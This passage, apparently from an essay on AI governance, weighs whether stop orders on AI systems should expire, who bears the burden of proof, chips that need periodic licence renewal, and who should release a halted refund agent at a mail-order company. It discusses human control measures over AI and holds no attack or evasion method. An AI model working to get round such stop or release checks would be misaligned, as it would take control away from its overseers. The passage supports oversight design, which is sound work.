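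Automatic expiry conflicts with the purpose of a latch. If the Fable 5 controls had expired after 14 days without renewal, they would have ended on 26 June, four days before the government lifted them. But an order with no end date, like those in the bill before Congress, could keep a harmless system off for years because an agency was slow or had lost interest.

If a stop order expires, the authority must show that the danger remains, whereas otherwise the company must show that it has gone. Whether the order expires matters more for AI than for most equipment because both claims are hard to prove about an opaque model, so whoever has to prove one will often lose. Some researchers propose computer chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their licence, which would put the burden on the company even before anything has gone wrong.

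One compromise is to require the authority to publish a decision with reasons by the deadline, but keep the system stopped until a person decides to restart it. If the authority missed the deadline, a court could order the release.

Most stopped agents will never come before a regulator. At the mail-order company, any clerk could be allowed to stop the refund agent, but the manager who has to clear the backlog of refunds is a poor choice to release it alone, because the backlog is a reason to hurry. A colleague from accounts has less reason to hurry, and checks a sample of new refunds against the courier's records before agreeing to the release.
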